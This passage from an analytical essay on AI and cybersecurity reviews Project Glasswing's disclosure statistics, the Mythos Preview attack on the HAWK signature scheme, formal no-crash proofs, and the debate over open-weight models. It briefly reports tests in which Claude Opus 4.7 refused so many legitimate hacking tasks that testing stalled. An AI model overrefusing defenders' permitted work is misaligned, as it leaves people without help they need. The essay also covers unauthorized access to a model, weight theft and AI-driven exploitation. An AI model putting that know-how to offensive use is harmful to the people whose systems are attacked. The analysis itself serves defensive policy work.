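The model soon found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

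Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures below, and the November figures come from the current version of the dashboard by Anthropic (2026):

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
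| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and fixed about 100. At that rate, clearing the existing queue would take almost four years, even with no new reports. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic does not hear about every fix. But the models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

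A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, which is short compared with a lead of several months. Most of the delay comes from reports waiting in a queue, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them more slowly. Companies that fix their own code have less of this problem. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker, publicly available model. First access therefore reduces the required lead mainly where the defender also has enough people to check and install fixes.

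Outsiders have questioned how much the program achieved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records after almost five months. The dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these figures.

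Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws while reports wait in a queue, attackers can find them too.

### How long did the head start last?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Glasswing announcement. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both substantially exceeded the earlier trend in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some testers had thought the two models were equal because they had used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

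Open-weight models took longer, and none had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index by mid-October, six months after the launch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 matched it, which would make the head start about five months. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos in April, so the defenders' head start over that group was close to zero. Every organization that joins the program is another place where this can happen. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in six months is then 26% with 50 members and 70% with 200. Expanding the program gets more software repaired, but it also makes the lead less reliable.

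Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, that is, building an attack that uses it. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but the evidence on discovery is mixed, so Anthropic may have exaggerated that ability. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview gave them five findings, of which only one was a real, though minor, security flaw.

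AISI concluded from its tests that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and left tests of well-defended networks for later. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had warned about the model, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

If Epoch AI is right, defenders outside the program could start looking for flaws without waiting for Mythos Preview, and so could attackers. The members' main advantage was having a model that could build attacks and so show that flaws were real. This saves time for human reviewers, who are the scarcest resource in the process.

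### A flaw found before anyone depended on the system

First access helps defenders most when nobody uses the system yet. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

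HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Breaking it requires recognizing that two lattices have the same shape seen from different angles. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of symmetry would make this easier, but not whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, and HAWK would have lost most of its appeal.

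Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST, the agency that runs the competition, lists it as withdrawn. HAWK was not yet in use, so no user had to install anything. In terms of Mosca's inequality, the exposure period and the switching time were both zero, so the defenders needed no lead. If HAWK had already been in use, they might have needed years to replace it.

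A criminal group with $1 million and access to the model could have paid for ten such searches. The flaw might not have stayed hidden for long anyway. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later that week.

HAWK was also a favorable case because the attack was easy to check. On a large server, the attack on the smallest version of HAWK is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes (The Hacker News, 2026). Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run that attack in practice, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming what the model had found in a week.

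### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Defenders don't need to find flaws before attackers do if they can prove that none exist. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. Similar work had previously taken experts years.

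The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. A program that passes a billion inputs can still fail on the next one, whereas a proof covers every input within its limits. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned the tests into exact mathematical statements and proved them, finding and fixing hundreds of bugs along the way. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could read that much, but a program can check the proofs, which avoids the slow human review that the AES attack needed.

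For the flaws that a proof rules out, the required lead is zero, however capable the attacker. But each proof has limits, most of which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

| What the proofs cover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs | Flaws in parts of a library that these tests never run |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Flaws that only larger inputs trigger |
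| Code compiled for RISC-V, one family of chips | Flaws in the versions for the chips in most phones and computers |
| A mathematical model of the chip and of Linux | Real equipment that behaves differently from the model |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Software that runs normally but does the wrong thing |

The last gap is probably the most important. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A program with this flaw accepts the forgery without crashing, so a no-crash proof would not have ruled the flaw out. Of the roughly 95 flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists in one public register, about a quarter are of this sort, including faulty login checks and flaws that allow forged signatures.

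Automated tools rarely catch logic bugs because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. All four methods search for bugs, so a more capable attacker may still find some that the defender missed. A proof can rule out logic bugs, but only if somebody has written down exactly what the software should do, which is possible for some programs. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

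Proofs like these could let an AI developer block some ways to steal a model's weights. They would not help against an employee who hands over a password, or against an argument that fools a debate judge, because good judgment has no formal definition.

### Preparing for attacks that succeed

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that cheaper training, unprotected releases and theft will spread dangerous capabilities. Controlling who has a capability therefore becomes harder over time, and it also blocks beneficial uses. The paper also recommends measures that reduce the harm from a capability once people have it.

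They divide these measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterward. The three correspond to the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success in the misuse safety case's formula.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Governments can discourage attempts by agreeing with other countries to trace and prosecute attackers, and by improving how they detect intruders. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and share warnings with one another. If an attack succeeds anyway, backup generators keep hospitals running, and engineers who have rehearsed a restart can restore power sooner.

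The effects multiply, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers have AI | 10 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Attackers have AI, no preparation | 10 | 30% | $100 million | $300 million |
| Attackers have AI, with preparation | 8 | 20% | $50 million | $80 million |

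Each attempt in the last row is twice as likely to succeed as before attackers had AI, but the expected damage is lower. No single preparation has to be very effective. A hospital generator also helps no matter how clever the attack on the grid was, provided the attackers cannot disable the generator too.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not estimate how well each would work. They also acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers, while open-weight models have been following the frontier within months. One way they recommend gaining time is staged release, which gives some users access before others, as in Project Glasswing. Adaptation can reduce the required lead, but defenders must do much of the preparation before that lead runs out.

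### Do open-weight models help defenders?

Some people think the quickest way to prepare defenders is to let everyone download capable models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

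Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

That result also supports part of Delangue's case. A defender under attack needs help with the same kinds of task as the attacker, and a closed model may refuse both. The defender can also lose access to the model, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models did in June. Programs that verify security professionals solve the problem of refusals for those who have already joined, but not the loss of access.

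Hugging Face, however, is a technology company with the staff to start using a new model within hours. Most hospitals have neither the staff nor the freedom to change their systems that quickly. An open-weight release thus helps the best-prepared defenders and all the attackers on the same day, and the slowest defenders much later. Papadatos's position is stronger when a safety argument depends on those slow defenders, while Delangue's is stronger for organizations that can act immediately, especially if attackers would soon get a similar model anyway.

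In early October 2026, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that their cyber risk was exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect, and Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Then came PHP2Shell, a serious flaw in the software platform GitLab, and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability.

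This is a reasonable adjustment, but the events of October are a poor test of what would have happened in April. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview. Glasswing's members also had six months to repair their software before October, whereas an April leak would have reached attackers before most of those repairs. It is also unclear whether open-weight models caused the October incidents, since researchers found the PHP attack with only some help from AI and attackers have other tools.

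### Harms that nobody can patch

All these approaches depend on defenders being able to repair or replace whatever attackers exploit. Some biological threats do not allow this. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but even if AI designed a vaccine in hours, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease spread. Early detection and stockpiles of protective equipment would reduce the damage, but they have to be in place beforehand and might not be enough. Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation is especially difficult when harm becomes permanent before society can respond.

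Human susceptibility to persuasion is another weakness that no update can remove. Bernardi and colleagues suggest countering election manipulation with public awareness campaigns and technical records that show where an image or video came from. Such records can expose a fake video, but not a misleading argument made from true statements. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters did not match the AI even with practice, and an AI adviser only partly protected people in the warden experiment.

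The remaining option for defenders is to remedy the harm, which depends on whether people can reverse the decision. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, but an AI company can't take back a model's weights after an employee has been talked into handing them over.
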